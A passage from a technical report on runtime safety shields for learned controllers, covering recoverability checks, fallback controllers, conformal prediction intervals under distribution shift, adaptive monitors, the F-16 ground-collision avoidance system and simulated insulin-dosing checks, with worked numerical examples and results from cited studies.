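This argument does not depend on the quality of the learned controller, which could choose its actions at random. The check has to predict only one learned action followed by the fallback's response, so it avoids predicting how a neural network would react to a long series of predicted states.

### Where the induction fails

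Step 2 fails if the model behind the predictions is wrong. In the braking example, the worst-case margin of +1.25 meters assumes a deceleration of 6 meters per second squared. The car needs at least 5.8 to stop within 38 meters from a speed of 21 meters per second, so it would collide if its brakes were 4% weaker than the model assumes. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4, the check classified the car's state as recoverable when it was already unrecoverable.

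Step 3 fails for the same reason, and this failure is more serious. The fallback can normally correct the learned controller when it does something unexpected, but if the check has misjudged what the fallback can do, no further controller can correct the mistake.

With probabilistic intervals, each step of the induction holds only with some probability, and the chances of failure add up. Suppose the system runs two checks per second, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying the next state as recoverable. By the union bound, the guaranteed probability of safety for a whole drive falls to zero after 1,000 checks, or a little over eight minutes. A wrong result doesn't always lead to an accident, since the next state may be recoverable anyway, but the proof no longer covers it. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation requires evidence that no failure is more likely than one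 in a billion flight hours. To meet that standard at two checks per second, each check could have a failure probability of at most about $10^{-13}$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) adds up these risks explicitly. The method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes and places ellipsoids around the predicted recovery. It then tests whether the ellipsoids stay within the limits and end inside a region that the fallback can keep the system in. If the risk is $10^{-4}$ per step and the assumptions hold, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with at least 90% probability.

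The permitted risk can shrink at every step so that the total stays finite over an unlimited run. In one sequence that Goodall gives, the total risk is at most 5%, and the permitted risk falls to about one in 200 million by step 1,000. A conformal interval at that level would need about 200 million held-out trajectories. Goodall can compute an ellipsoid for any level by assuming bell-shaped errors, but the result depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where there are hardly any data to test that assumption.

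A new sensor reading can also break the induction, even if its error stays within the stated bounds. Suppose the car in the example starts braking, and after one step its true gap is 30.75 meters and its true speed is 17 meters per second, but the sensors report 28.75 meters and 18 meters per second. With errors of up to 2 meters and 1 meter per second, the worst case is a gap of 26.75 meters at 19 meters per second, which gives a margin of −3.3. But the previous prediction had already ruled out that combination. If the program keeps only the states consistent with both the prediction and the new reading, the worst-case margin remains +1.25.

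### How much depends on the fallback

A better fallback can recover from more states, so the check needs to override the learned controller less often. Li and Bastani, whose robust version of shielding puts tubes around the predicted recovery, compared a fallback that planned with the full nonlinear dynamics to one that used a linear approximation. When balancing a pole on a cart, the nonlinear fallback could bring the pole upright from many more combinations of angle and speed. All the simulated runs stayed safe with either fallback, but the system with the linear fallback overrode the learned controller more often and, on the two nonlinear tasks, succeeded much less often.

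They also tested shielding without tubes, which ignores random disturbances when it simulates the recovery, and found it only slightly safer than using no shield. However, their own guarantee has a weak point at the end of the recovery. They used long sampled simulations to estimate the region where the system can stay safely, and they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system will remain there.

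In Goodall's method, a weak fallback can leave the learned controller with no chance to act. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield overrode the learned controller at every step, although the robot never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright. Goodall attributes such limits to the quality of the fallback and the small region in which it can provably hold the robot. The method assumes that the designer already has both, a strong assumption for a system with unknown dynamics. The final controllers had no observed violations on any of the ten tasks, although some violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was well calibrated.

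A fallback that always keeps the system safe can still prevent it from doing its job. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal behind an obstacle and the fallback stops it. The learned controller proposes the same path again, the check rejects it, and the robot stays where it is. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by planning the recovery instead of always braking.

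When the check rejects an action, their program searches for a sequence of actions that makes progress toward the goal. The ordinary fallback must be able to recover from every state along the way. The search looks only five steps ahead, so it uses the learned controller's estimate of future reward to judge what comes afterward. The robot carries out the first action and the cycle starts again. If the search finds no such sequence, the ordinary fallback acts, so the proof by induction still applies. During training, the learned controller receives a penalty for each rejected action and learns from the planned recoveries.

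Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated tasks and report 76% fewer interventions than ordinary model predictive shielding, the next best method, and 29% higher returns. Their table shows an average of 21 interventions per episode on the eight tasks with moving obstacles, compared with 90 for ordinary shielding, which matches the 76%. (Their text gives 24.7 and 124.1, a reduction of 80%.) The reduction varied a lot between tasks. A robot with two driven wheels needed 90% fewer interventions to pass through two rotating gates, but only 27% fewer to avoid obstacles moving across its path. On the five tasks with fixed obstacles, neither method intervened by this measure.

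The 76% measures how little the shield interferes, not safety, since both methods are safe by construction if the model is perfect. Banerjee and colleagues require a perfect deterministic model, which isn't available for real patients or roads. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step. The car in the braking example would travel 8 meters in that time, more than its entire margin even by the best guess. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to shorten the delay considerably, but until then a car would have to start braking while the planner is still searching.

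### RAMPS and its error bound

The methods of Li and Bastani and of Banerjee and colleagues need a model that someone already has. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, instead learn a linear model from data and allow for its errors. Their method, RAMPS, works on simulated robots with up to 348 state components. The model predicts the next state as

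$$z_{k+1} = A z_k + B u_k + c + w_k ,$$

where $z_k$ is the state or a list of features that a neural network computes from it, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is the model's error. No component of the error may exceed a bound $\varepsilon$.

RAMPS combines this model with a control barrier function, which is a safety margin with a limit on how fast it may fall. If the margin is now $h$, it must be at least $\lambda h$ after one step and $\lambda^j h$ after $j$ steps, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The predicted margin must exceed this minimum by at least the accumulated model error. If the margin is now 10, $\lambda = 0.8$ and each step adds 0.5 to the accumulated error, the predicted margin must be at least 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 after one step and 6.4 + 1 = 7.4 after two.

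Ambadkar and colleagues use a pendulum that must not swing past a certain angle to illustrate why a safety check needs to look several steps ahead. In their model, a motor changes the pendulum's speed in the first step and its angle only in the second, so a one-step check can't find any action that keeps the angle within its limit.

At each step, RAMPS looks for a sequence of actions that meets all these conditions and whose first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal. It uses the longest horizon for which such a sequence exists, up to five steps in the experiments. Because the model is linear, the search takes less than half a millisecond on average. If no such sequence exists for any horizon, a separate fallback takes over.

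However, the conditions don't require the sequence to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. In the braking example with exact measurements, a five-step plan could hold the speed for one step and then brake for four. The car would end up 2 meters from the obstacle, still moving at 8 meters per second, and it would need 5.3 meters to stop. If the model error is negligible, this plan meets every condition with $\lambda = 0.5$ but fails with $\lambda = 0.8$, because the gap after five steps must then be at least 13 meters. Immediate full braking also fails with $\lambda = 0.8$, so a strict $\lambda$ would make the car brake much earlier than necessary. Ambadkar and colleagues also found that an overly strict value harmed both safety and reward.

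They avoid this problem in their main theorem by assuming that a suitable sequence exists at every step. Under that assumption, the system stays safe if the model error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, a sequence existed at more than 98% of steps. At that rate, a robot that takes 1,000 steps could still face up to 20 at which the theorem doesn't apply.

The error bound $\varepsilon$ comes from held-out data. Ambadkar and colleagues sort $N$ one-step errors and use the one at a chosen quantile $q$, such as the 99th percentile. They prove that a new error exceeds this bound with probability at most

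$$\delta = 1 - q + \frac{1}{(2N)^{1/3}} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 2^{1/3} N^{2/3}} .$$

By the union bound, the system then stays safe for $K$ steps with probability at least $1 - K\delta$, again provided that a suitable sequence exists at every step. With $N$ = 10,000 and $q$ = 0.99, $\delta$ is 4.7%, and the guaranteed probability reaches zero after 21 steps. Most of this $\delta$ comes from the second term, which is large because the proof is loose rather than because the model is bad. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives a $\delta$ of 1.01% for the same data, which extends the guarantee to 99 steps. More data cannot extend it past 100 steps at this quantile, because 1% of errors exceed the 99th percentile by definition.

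The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent draws from one distribution, but successive errors of a moving robot usually aren't. The states it visits also change as the learned controller improves and the shield intervenes, so an error bound from earlier data may be too low. RAMPS retrains the model and updates the bound from time to time, which reduces this problem but doesn't make the assumption true. The bound therefore shows that large errors are rare in data like the held-out data, but not that they are rare in the few states where the robot is about to fall, or that a safe action exists there.

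The experiments suggest that RAMPS reduces violations but does not eliminate them. The table gives the average number of violations during training for three versions of RAMPS and for the competing methods that could be trained.

| Simulated task | RAMPS | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25–69 | 87–495 |
| Hopper | 49–193 | 459–703 |
| Cheetah | 7–26 | 122–185 |
| Ant | 111–242 | 1,221–1,883 |
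| Humanoid | 11–154 | 172–319 |

When Ambadkar and colleagues removed the allowance for model error from the conditions, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings. A more accurate model mainly improved performance. On the cheetah, a simple linear regression had the fewest violations, but its larger error bound led to bigger corrections and lower rewards than with the learned-feature model.

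### Reachability values instead of simulation

A check can avoid simulating the fallback at every step if it already knows the lowest margin that the system will reach once the fallback takes over. This number is the state's reachability value. If $h(x)$ is the present margin and $x'$ is the next state under the fallback, the value satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\big(h(x),\, V(x')\big) ,$$

because the lowest margin occurs either now or later. A state is recoverable if $V(x)$ is positive, so the check only has to compute $V$ for the states that the learned action may lead to. For the braking car, the gap minus the stopping distance is exactly this value, and no simulation is needed.

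Few systems have such a simple formula. A program can compute the values on a grid of states, but with 100 grid points per component, the grid needs 10,000 points for two components and a trillion for six. Goodall therefore considers grid methods impractical for systems with many components. A neural network can approximate the values instead, as in the safety filters of Tabbara and colleagues and of Huriot and colleagues.

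The network's errors then directly affect when the override happens. In the braking example, waiting one step leads to a true value of −3.3 meters. A network that overestimates this value by 4 meters returns +0.7, and the car continues until it can no longer stop. The calibrated correction that Tabbara and colleagues subtract reduces this risk. Designers can also adapt the threshold during operation.

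Simulation is less reliable for long recoveries because prediction errors grow with the length of the recovery. Hobbs and colleagues note that a large precomputed safe region shortens the simulation but is harder to find. Simulation adapts more easily when the surroundings change, because the program only has to update the model instead of recomputing the region. A program could also combine the two approaches, for instance by simulating the first second of braking, when the obstacle's movement matters most, and using a reachability value for the rest.

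### When no action has a positive margin

The induction assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state and never leaves the recoverable set. In practice, the system can end up outside this set if a pedestrian steps into the road or a faulty prediction lets it drift out. The worst-case margin may then be negative for both the learned action and the fallback.

This doesn't make an accident certain. If the gap in the braking example is 37 meters instead of 40, the worst-case margin is −1.75 with immediate braking and −12.25 after waiting one step. But by the best guess, immediate braking still stops the car 3.7 meters short of the obstacle. Choosing the action with the larger worst-case margin is a reasonable default here, and better than always using the fallback, because a fallback that brakes in a straight line may have a lower margin than a learned controller that is already steering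 around the obstacle.

The margin is a poor guide when a collision is certain, because it doesn't measure harm. If the car brakes from 30 meters, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 meters per second. If it waits another step and brakes from 20 meters, it hits at 12.6 meters per second, with four times the energy. Braking is therefore worthwhile even though it can't prevent the collision. The cost formula from the previous section misses this benefit because it treats every collision as equally harmful. To choose the least harmful action, a designer needs to estimate how much harm each action would cause, including to other people. For example, swerving may leave a larger margin to the obstacle ahead but put the car in the path of a cyclist.

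A human can sometimes prevent harm when neither controller can. The patient with 1.5 units of active insulin can eat something sugary, so the system should suspend the pump and sound an alarm early enough for the food to take effect. The car's driver has only two seconds before the collision, which is too little time to understand the situation and take over. Handing control to a human is therefore not a safe fallback in itself. The designer has to account for the person's reaction time in the prediction, and for the possibility that the person doesn't respond.

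### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of a recoverability check for situations where the pilot may not respond. F-16 fighter aircraft have used it since the fall of 2014. Its designers wanted it to take over only at the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, because taking over earlier would interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose.

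The May 2016 rescue described at the start of this report shows how little time this leaves. Hobbs and colleagues report that an automatic voice warned the unconscious student about his altitude just above 11,000 feet and told him to pull up at around 8,000. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three orders to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The automatic recovery began at about the time of the third order. The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet per second on average and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, so a three-second delay could have used up most or all of the remaining height.

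This rescue is well documented, and video of it became public in September 2016, but we can't estimate a success rate from one rescue. The conditions also favored a recoverability check. Engineers know the F-16's flight behavior well, the ground doesn't move, and the recovery is the same every time. An insulin pump has none of these advantages. Auto GCAS also guards human pilots, who rarely fly toward the ground until only an immediate pull-up can save them. A learned controller that gains reward by operating close to its limits might bring its system to a similar point many times a day, and the fallback would have to work each time.

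## What happens when conditions differ from those on which the intervals were calibrated?

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past errors, so its coverage is guaranteed only if new errors resemble the old ones. New errors may differ because the environment has changed, because overrides take the system into different states, or because the program tends to choose actions whose predictions are too optimistic.

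### Three ways to lose coverage

Suppose that in the calibration data, a glucose predictor's errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 7 mg/dL. The 95% interval extends 13.7 mg/dL to either side of the prediction, and glucose falls below it 2.5% of the time. The patient then takes up a sport that the predictor doesn't account for, and glucose now averages 7 mg/dL below the prediction. It falls below the interval 17% of the time.

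Coverage can also fall in an unchanged environment, because the override changes which states the system visits. Suppose the predictor misses 2% of the time while insulin is flowing and 20% of the time while the pump is suspended. If the pump was suspended in 1% of the calibration data, the average miss rate was 2.2%. If the check now suspends it 15% of the time, the miss rate is 4.7%. An engineer can recalibrate with the check in place, but the new intervals cause different overrides, which change the states again. Huriot and colleagues found such errors in a learned safety filter that they had trained on the ordinary controller's trajectories, because the filter then took the system to other states.

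The choice of action is another cause. Suppose several doses would each bring glucose to exactly 70 mg/dL. Their true margins are all zero, so none should pass a check for "above 70." The predicted margins have independent errors with a standard deviation of 7, and the check passes a dose if its predicted margin is above 11.5, so each dose has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. A program that always proposes the dose with the highest predicted margin selects the largest overestimate.

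| Number of doses compared | Average predicted margin of the chosen dose | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | +5.9 | 14% |
| 10 | +10.8 | 40% |
| 100 | +17.6 | 99% |

In practice, the errors for similar doses are partly shared, since an unannounced snack affects all of them. If the errors were completely shared, the chance would stay at 5%. The same bias affects a check that picks the action with the larger worst-case margin when no action is safe.

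With ten doses, an engineer can correct for this by giving each dose a miss probability of 0.5%, which raises the required margin from 11.5 to 18.0. By the union bound, the chance that any of the ten lower bounds is too high is then at most 5%, even if the errors are related. A less cautious method calibrates only on the errors of the doses the program chose, which works as long as the selection rule stays the same.

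### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction widens the intervals to allow for a change in the environment. The wider intervals maintain coverage for every distribution of trajectories within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of the calibration distribution. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) apply this method to runtime checks in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

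If this distance is at most 0.03, an interval that misses 2% of the time in the old conditions misses at most 5% of the time in the new ones. To keep the miss probability at $\delta$, the engineer therefore has to calibrate for $\delta - \epsilon$. With $k$ held-out errors, the radius is the $p$th smallest, where

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta+\epsilon) \rceil .$$

With 99 held-out errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is the 95th smallest error if $\epsilon = 0$, the 98th if $\epsilon = 0.03$ and the largest if $\epsilon = 0.04$. If $\epsilon = 0.045$, the engineer needs at least 199 errors to get a finite radius. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.05, the interval is infinite however much data there is, because the new conditions could produce arbitrarily large errors in 5% of cases.

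This also makes the union bound impractical, because dividing $\delta = 0.05$ among twelve time steps would require $\epsilon$ to be below 0.004. Zhao and colleagues instead calibrate on one number per trajectory, so $\epsilon$ only has to be below $\delta$.

Choosing $\epsilon$ is the hard part. To test their method, Zhao and colleagues estimated it by computing the prediction errors for trajectories from the old and new conditions, fitting a smooth curve to each set and measuring the difference between the curves. For a simulated robot arm, they used 800 trajectories from each condition. An engineer with that many trajectories from the new conditions could calibrate on them instead. Zhao and colleagues say that in practice $\epsilon$ can be treated as a tuning parameter, and they note in their 2025 extension to groups of drones that it is often not known exactly beforehand.

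A small physical change can produce a larger total variation distance than intuition suggests. In the robot-arm test, the arm picked up a box from a random position in a square with sides of 20 centimeters. The new conditions moved this square by 1 centimeter along both axes. The two squares overlap by 90.25%, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions is almost 0.10, even though the arm's task is nearly the same. The estimated distance between the distributions of prediction errors was smaller, at 0.051 for one method and 0.076 for the others. This is possible because computing an error from a trajectory can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it.

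Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on the altitude of a simulated F-16, with a target of 80% coverage. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet to the calibration flights and 3.5 feet to the test flights, and estimated $\epsilon$ as 0.142. With 2,000 calibration flights, correcting for this difference raises the required rank from 1,601 to 1,885. The method needed the correction to reach the target when they calibrated the margin directly, but not when they calibrated predicted states or individual conditions, because those intervals were already conservative enough.

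If the true distance is larger than $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by the difference. An engineer who plans for $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$ may get a miss rate of up to 12% if the true distance is 0.10. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found such an excess in two simulated driving tasks. They had set $\delta$ to 0.1 in both tasks, and $\epsilon$ to 0.08 in one and 0.03 in the other. The estimated distances exceeded both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ in every test, and coverage fell below the 90% target. Because the distances exceeded $\delta$, setting $\epsilon$ high enough to cover them would have made the intervals infinite.

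### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need a limit on how much conditions change. It adjusts the intervals during operation, using a rule that Huriot and colleagues take from Gibbs and Candès:

$$\alpha(t+1) = \alpha(t) + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}(t)) .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha(t)$ is the error level used to set the interval at step $t$, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustments. The value of $\mathrm{err}(t)$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers the error level by 0.04, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.01. The level therefore stays steady with four hits for every miss, which is a miss rate of 20%.

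Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}(t) - \alpha = \frac{\alpha(1)-\alpha(T+1)}{\lambda T} .$$

The right side shrinks with time because $\alpha(t)$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the level rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The average miss rate therefore differs from its target by at most

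$$\frac{\max\{\alpha(1),\,1-\alpha(1)\}+\lambda}{\lambda T} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\alpha(1) = 0.2$ and 600 steps, the bound is 0.85/30, or about 0.028. If the target is also 0.2, the average miss rate is between 17.2% and 22.8%, whatever happens in the environment. Lin and colleagues give separate bounds for too many and too few misses, and the bound for too many is tighter. With these values it is 0.25/30, or about 0.008, so at most 125 of the 600 intervals can miss.

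A smaller $\lambda$ makes the intervals change more smoothly but weakens the guarantee. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the value Lin and colleagues use, the two-sided bound for this example is 0.27.

### Misses can cluster at dangerous moments

The long-run bound limits the number of misses but not when they occur. With a target of 5%, a glucose check that runs every 5 minutes may miss about 14 times a day. Even with the day's miss rate on target, those misses could all be consecutive and last 70 minutes, which is long enough to hide an entire episode of low glucose.

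How quickly the adaptive rule responds to a run of misses depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and a starting level of 0.05, it can take about ten misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. The response is slower after a calm period. A whole day without a miss raises the level from 0.05 to 0.12, which narrows the intervals, and it can then take about 25 misses in a row, or two hours, before the interval becomes infinite. The rule adjusts only to whether the intervals miss, so even if the day was calm because the patient was asleep, it narrows the intervals until some of them miss.

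Feedback also arrives late. When a check predicts glucose half an hour ahead, it takes half an hour to find out whether the interval missed, and in a car, the first miss may be a collision. Lin and colleagues found that the share of their simulated cars that met the safety requirement dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), the method of Huriot and colleagues, uses the adaptive rule to decide when to override a controller that works from camera images. A network estimates a safety value for each action, which is roughly the reachability value of the state that action leads to.

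1. The system carries out an action and receives the next image.
2. The network computes an updated safety value from this image. If the earlier estimate was higher, the difference is the error. An estimate that was too low counts as an error of zero.
3. The program adds the error to its history and updates $\alpha(t)$.
4. It takes the $1-\alpha(t)$ quantile of all past errors as a correction $q$.
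5. The ordinary controller's next action passes if its estimated safety value exceeds $q$ plus a small allowance. Otherwise the learned safe controller acts.

Suppose the next action has an estimated value of 1.5, the correction is 0.9 and the allowance is 0.2. The action passes because 1.5 is more than 1.1, the sum of the correction and the allowance. If several large errors raise the correction to 1.6, the same action triggers an override. The method doesn't check the first action. After that action, the history is still too short to determine the quantile, so the program sets the correction to infinity and the learned safe controller acts. With an error level of 0.2, this lasts for the first few checks, so the method starts out more cautious than a fixed threshold.

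The feedback comes from the same network as the prediction. If the network always places an obstacle 3 meters too far away, the earlier and updated values are both too high, and the recorded error may be zero. Huriot and colleagues assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany real changes in safety, but they don't prove it.

In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times per run while avoiding two obstacles that its ordinary controller ignored. The researchers compared ACoFi with a filter that used a fixed threshold, and also disturbed the car's speed or steering by up to 100% of its usual value. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with $\alpha = 0.2$. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is 0.1 or less.

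| Conditions | Unsafe steps: no filter | Unsafe steps: fixed | Unsafe steps: ACoFi | Override steps: fixed | Override steps: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached the goal five times in every run. ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps in all four conditions, but it also overrode the controller more often, and more than twice as often in familiar conditions. A fixed threshold set high enough to cause the same number of overrides might have achieved some of the same reduction. The long-run bound can't explain the result, since it would allow up to 125 misses per run.

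The second test, CarGoal, gives better evidence that adapting the threshold helps. A simulated car had to use only images to reach as many goals as possible among fixed hazards and movable cubes. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Override steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
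| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, ACoFi had less than a third as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold with slightly fewer overrides, so it must have overridden the controller at better moments. At $\alpha = 0.1$, unsafe steps fell to 19.9, but the car reached only 20 goals in 25 runs (0.80 per run). It reached 29 with the fixed threshold and 148 without a filter, so both filters prevented it from doing most of its task.

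"Unsafe" in both tables refers to the learned safety value, not to collisions with obstacles. The learned safe controller chooses actions to which the same network assigns high values, so it may favor states whose values are too high, as in the example with ten doses. The results would count those states as safe. The simulators provide the true distance to the nearest obstacle, so counting actual collisions would have been more convincing.

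Huriot and colleagues also apply the long-run limit to the ordinary controller's steps alone, but this doesn't follow from their theorem, which covers all steps taken together. In CarGoal at $\alpha = 0.1$, the ordinary controller acted in about 537 of 1,000 steps. If all of the roughly 100 permitted misses occurred in those steps, the miss rate among them would be 19%.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

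Another response is to detect inputs unlike the training data and hand control to the fallback. Lin and colleagues object that unfamiliar conditions aren't necessarily unsafe. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the trajectories differed greatly from those in training, but the pole stayed within its limits. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have caused needless overrides in those settings.

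Their own monitor predicts the safety margin and adjusts its threshold with adaptive conformal inference. It also saves the trajectories with large prediction errors, groups similar ones and trains a new predictor for each group. During operation, the monitor uses the predictor whose training data best match the recent trajectory. This keeps the original predictor available for familiar conditions.

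Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a car in a hallway, with either 5 of its 21 distance sensors missing or noise added to all of them. They also tested it on a race car among up to five other vehicles instead of the usual one. The table gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted), followed by precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

| Method | 5 sensors missing | Noisy sensors | 5 other vehicles |
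|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess only | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with new predictors | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

When sensors were missing, the adaptive threshold did no better than the ordinary one, and only the new predictors raised recall substantially. But these predictors had been trained on data from the same kind of fault, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would perform the first time a fault occurs. The low recall of robust conformal prediction is surprising, because with the same calibration data its intervals are never narrower than ordinary ones, so it should raise at least as many alarms.

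The missing and noisy sensors affected only the car's controller. The monitor received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a real monitor may not have. If it had used the faulty sensors too, its predictions would probably have been worse.

### Predicting safety from images

A check that predicts future images can produce predictions unlike the training data. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use one network to forecast camera images and another, the evaluator, to judge whether the forecast shows a safe state.

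Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator without new labels. They make several altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it slightly or changing its contrast, and then adjust the network so that its combined prediction for these copies becomes more certain. The table gives the share of unsafe images that the evaluator classified as safe. The unfamiliar images are 500 hand-labeled forecasts that differed strongly from the training data.

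| System | Familiar images | Unfamiliar, not adapted | Unfamiliar, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 0.42% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Simulated pole on a cart | 0.53% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Small physical car | 2.69% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

For the racing car, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 99.56% on familiar images to 63.94% on unfamiliar ones. Adaptation raised it to 81.65% but slightly lowered the score on familiar images, to 97.13%. The gain was much smaller for the pole, so the benefit depends on the system. Adaptation also rewards certainty rather than accuracy, so if an unsafe image looks safe in all its altered copies, the adjustment makes the wrong answer more certain.

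### Refining proven bounds during operation

If engineers know the form of the system's equations but not all the numbers in them, a shield can start with cautious bounds on the unknown numbers and tighten them as measurements arrive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is $B$, the train can certainly slow down at a rate of

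$$\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi} ,$$

where $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ an upper bound on $\varphi$. The shield allows a command only if the train could still stop in time at this rate after the next control cycle.

Suppose the train is moving at 30 meters per second and $B$ is 1 meter per second squared. With initial bounds of 0.7 for $\theta$ and 0.1 for $\varphi$, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6, and the train needs 750 meters to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 529 meters. The train can then maintain its speed for longer before braking without losing the guarantee.

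Engineers prove the shield safe once, in advance, for all bounds that contain the true values. The proof requires that tighter bounds never make the shield change a state's classification from safe to unsafe. The program then only has to update the bounds, which is much less work than proving safety again. Because the measurements are noisy, the bounds hold only with a stated probability, so the safety guarantee is also probabilistic and depends on the assumed noise distribution.

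In this example, the bounds can only tighten, which is correct if $\theta$ and $\varphi$ never change. If rain then reduces the actual braking rate to 0.6, a train that starts braking 529 meters before its stopping point will overrun it by 221 meters.

To handle varying conditions, the engineer has to model how they vary. Feng and colleagues do this for a track of unknown slope by assuming a limit on how quickly the slope's effect on acceleration can change along the track. A measurement then gives a tight bound near where it was taken and a looser one farther away. A similar limit on how quickly braking can weaken over time would loosen the bounds from older measurements, but the engineer would have to know that limit before rain weakens the braking.

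## What have tests in insulin dosing found?

Insulin dosing suits a predictive check because a wrong dose does its harm long afterward. Insulin under the skin takes effect slowly and keeps working for hours, and a pump can't remove it, so suspending the pump once the sensor shows 65 mg/dL does little at first. During sleep, low glucose can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness or death. The limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL are standard in diabetes care, so a designer doesn't have to invent a safety margin. The two main tests of checks with learned predictors took place in simulators, but real patients have used pumps with a much simpler version of such a check.

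### A check on 30 simulated patients

Dong and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical experiments. They simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children for 85 days each and trained one neural network per age group on 70 of those days. Each network uses the past 30 minutes of glucose readings, meals and insulin doses to predict the next 30 minutes in 3-minute steps. Thirty runs with random dropout give a 95% interval at each step, and the STL-U rules convert these intervals into a score range.

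As described earlier, the check cuts background insulin to 80% or to zero when the worst-case margin against the lower limit is negative. It also does two things that go beyond preventing lows:

- If the worst-case margin against the upper limit of 180 is negative, it raises background insulin to 120% of the default, or to 150% if the interval reaches above 250 mg/dL.
- It gives the insulin for a planned meal early, for example up to 45 minutes before the meal, unless present or predicted glucose is below 70.

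Caution about high glucose can therefore mean more insulin for a patient who may not need it. Suppose the best guess is 130 mg/dL and the interval runs from 75 to 185. The worst-case margin is +5 against the lower limit and −5 against the upper one, so the check raises background insulin to 120%. If the interval were 65 to 195, both margins would be negative, and the check would cut insulin to 80% because the rule for lows takes precedence. The best guess is the same in both cases, so the difference in dose comes only from the width of the interval.

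### Tuning dropout to the requirement

The width depends on the dropout setting. Dong and colleagues compared four kinds of dropout at various rates and chose the setting with the lowest loss on validation data. The loss is

$$-\beta\,\eta_r + (1-\beta)\,\eta_d ,$$

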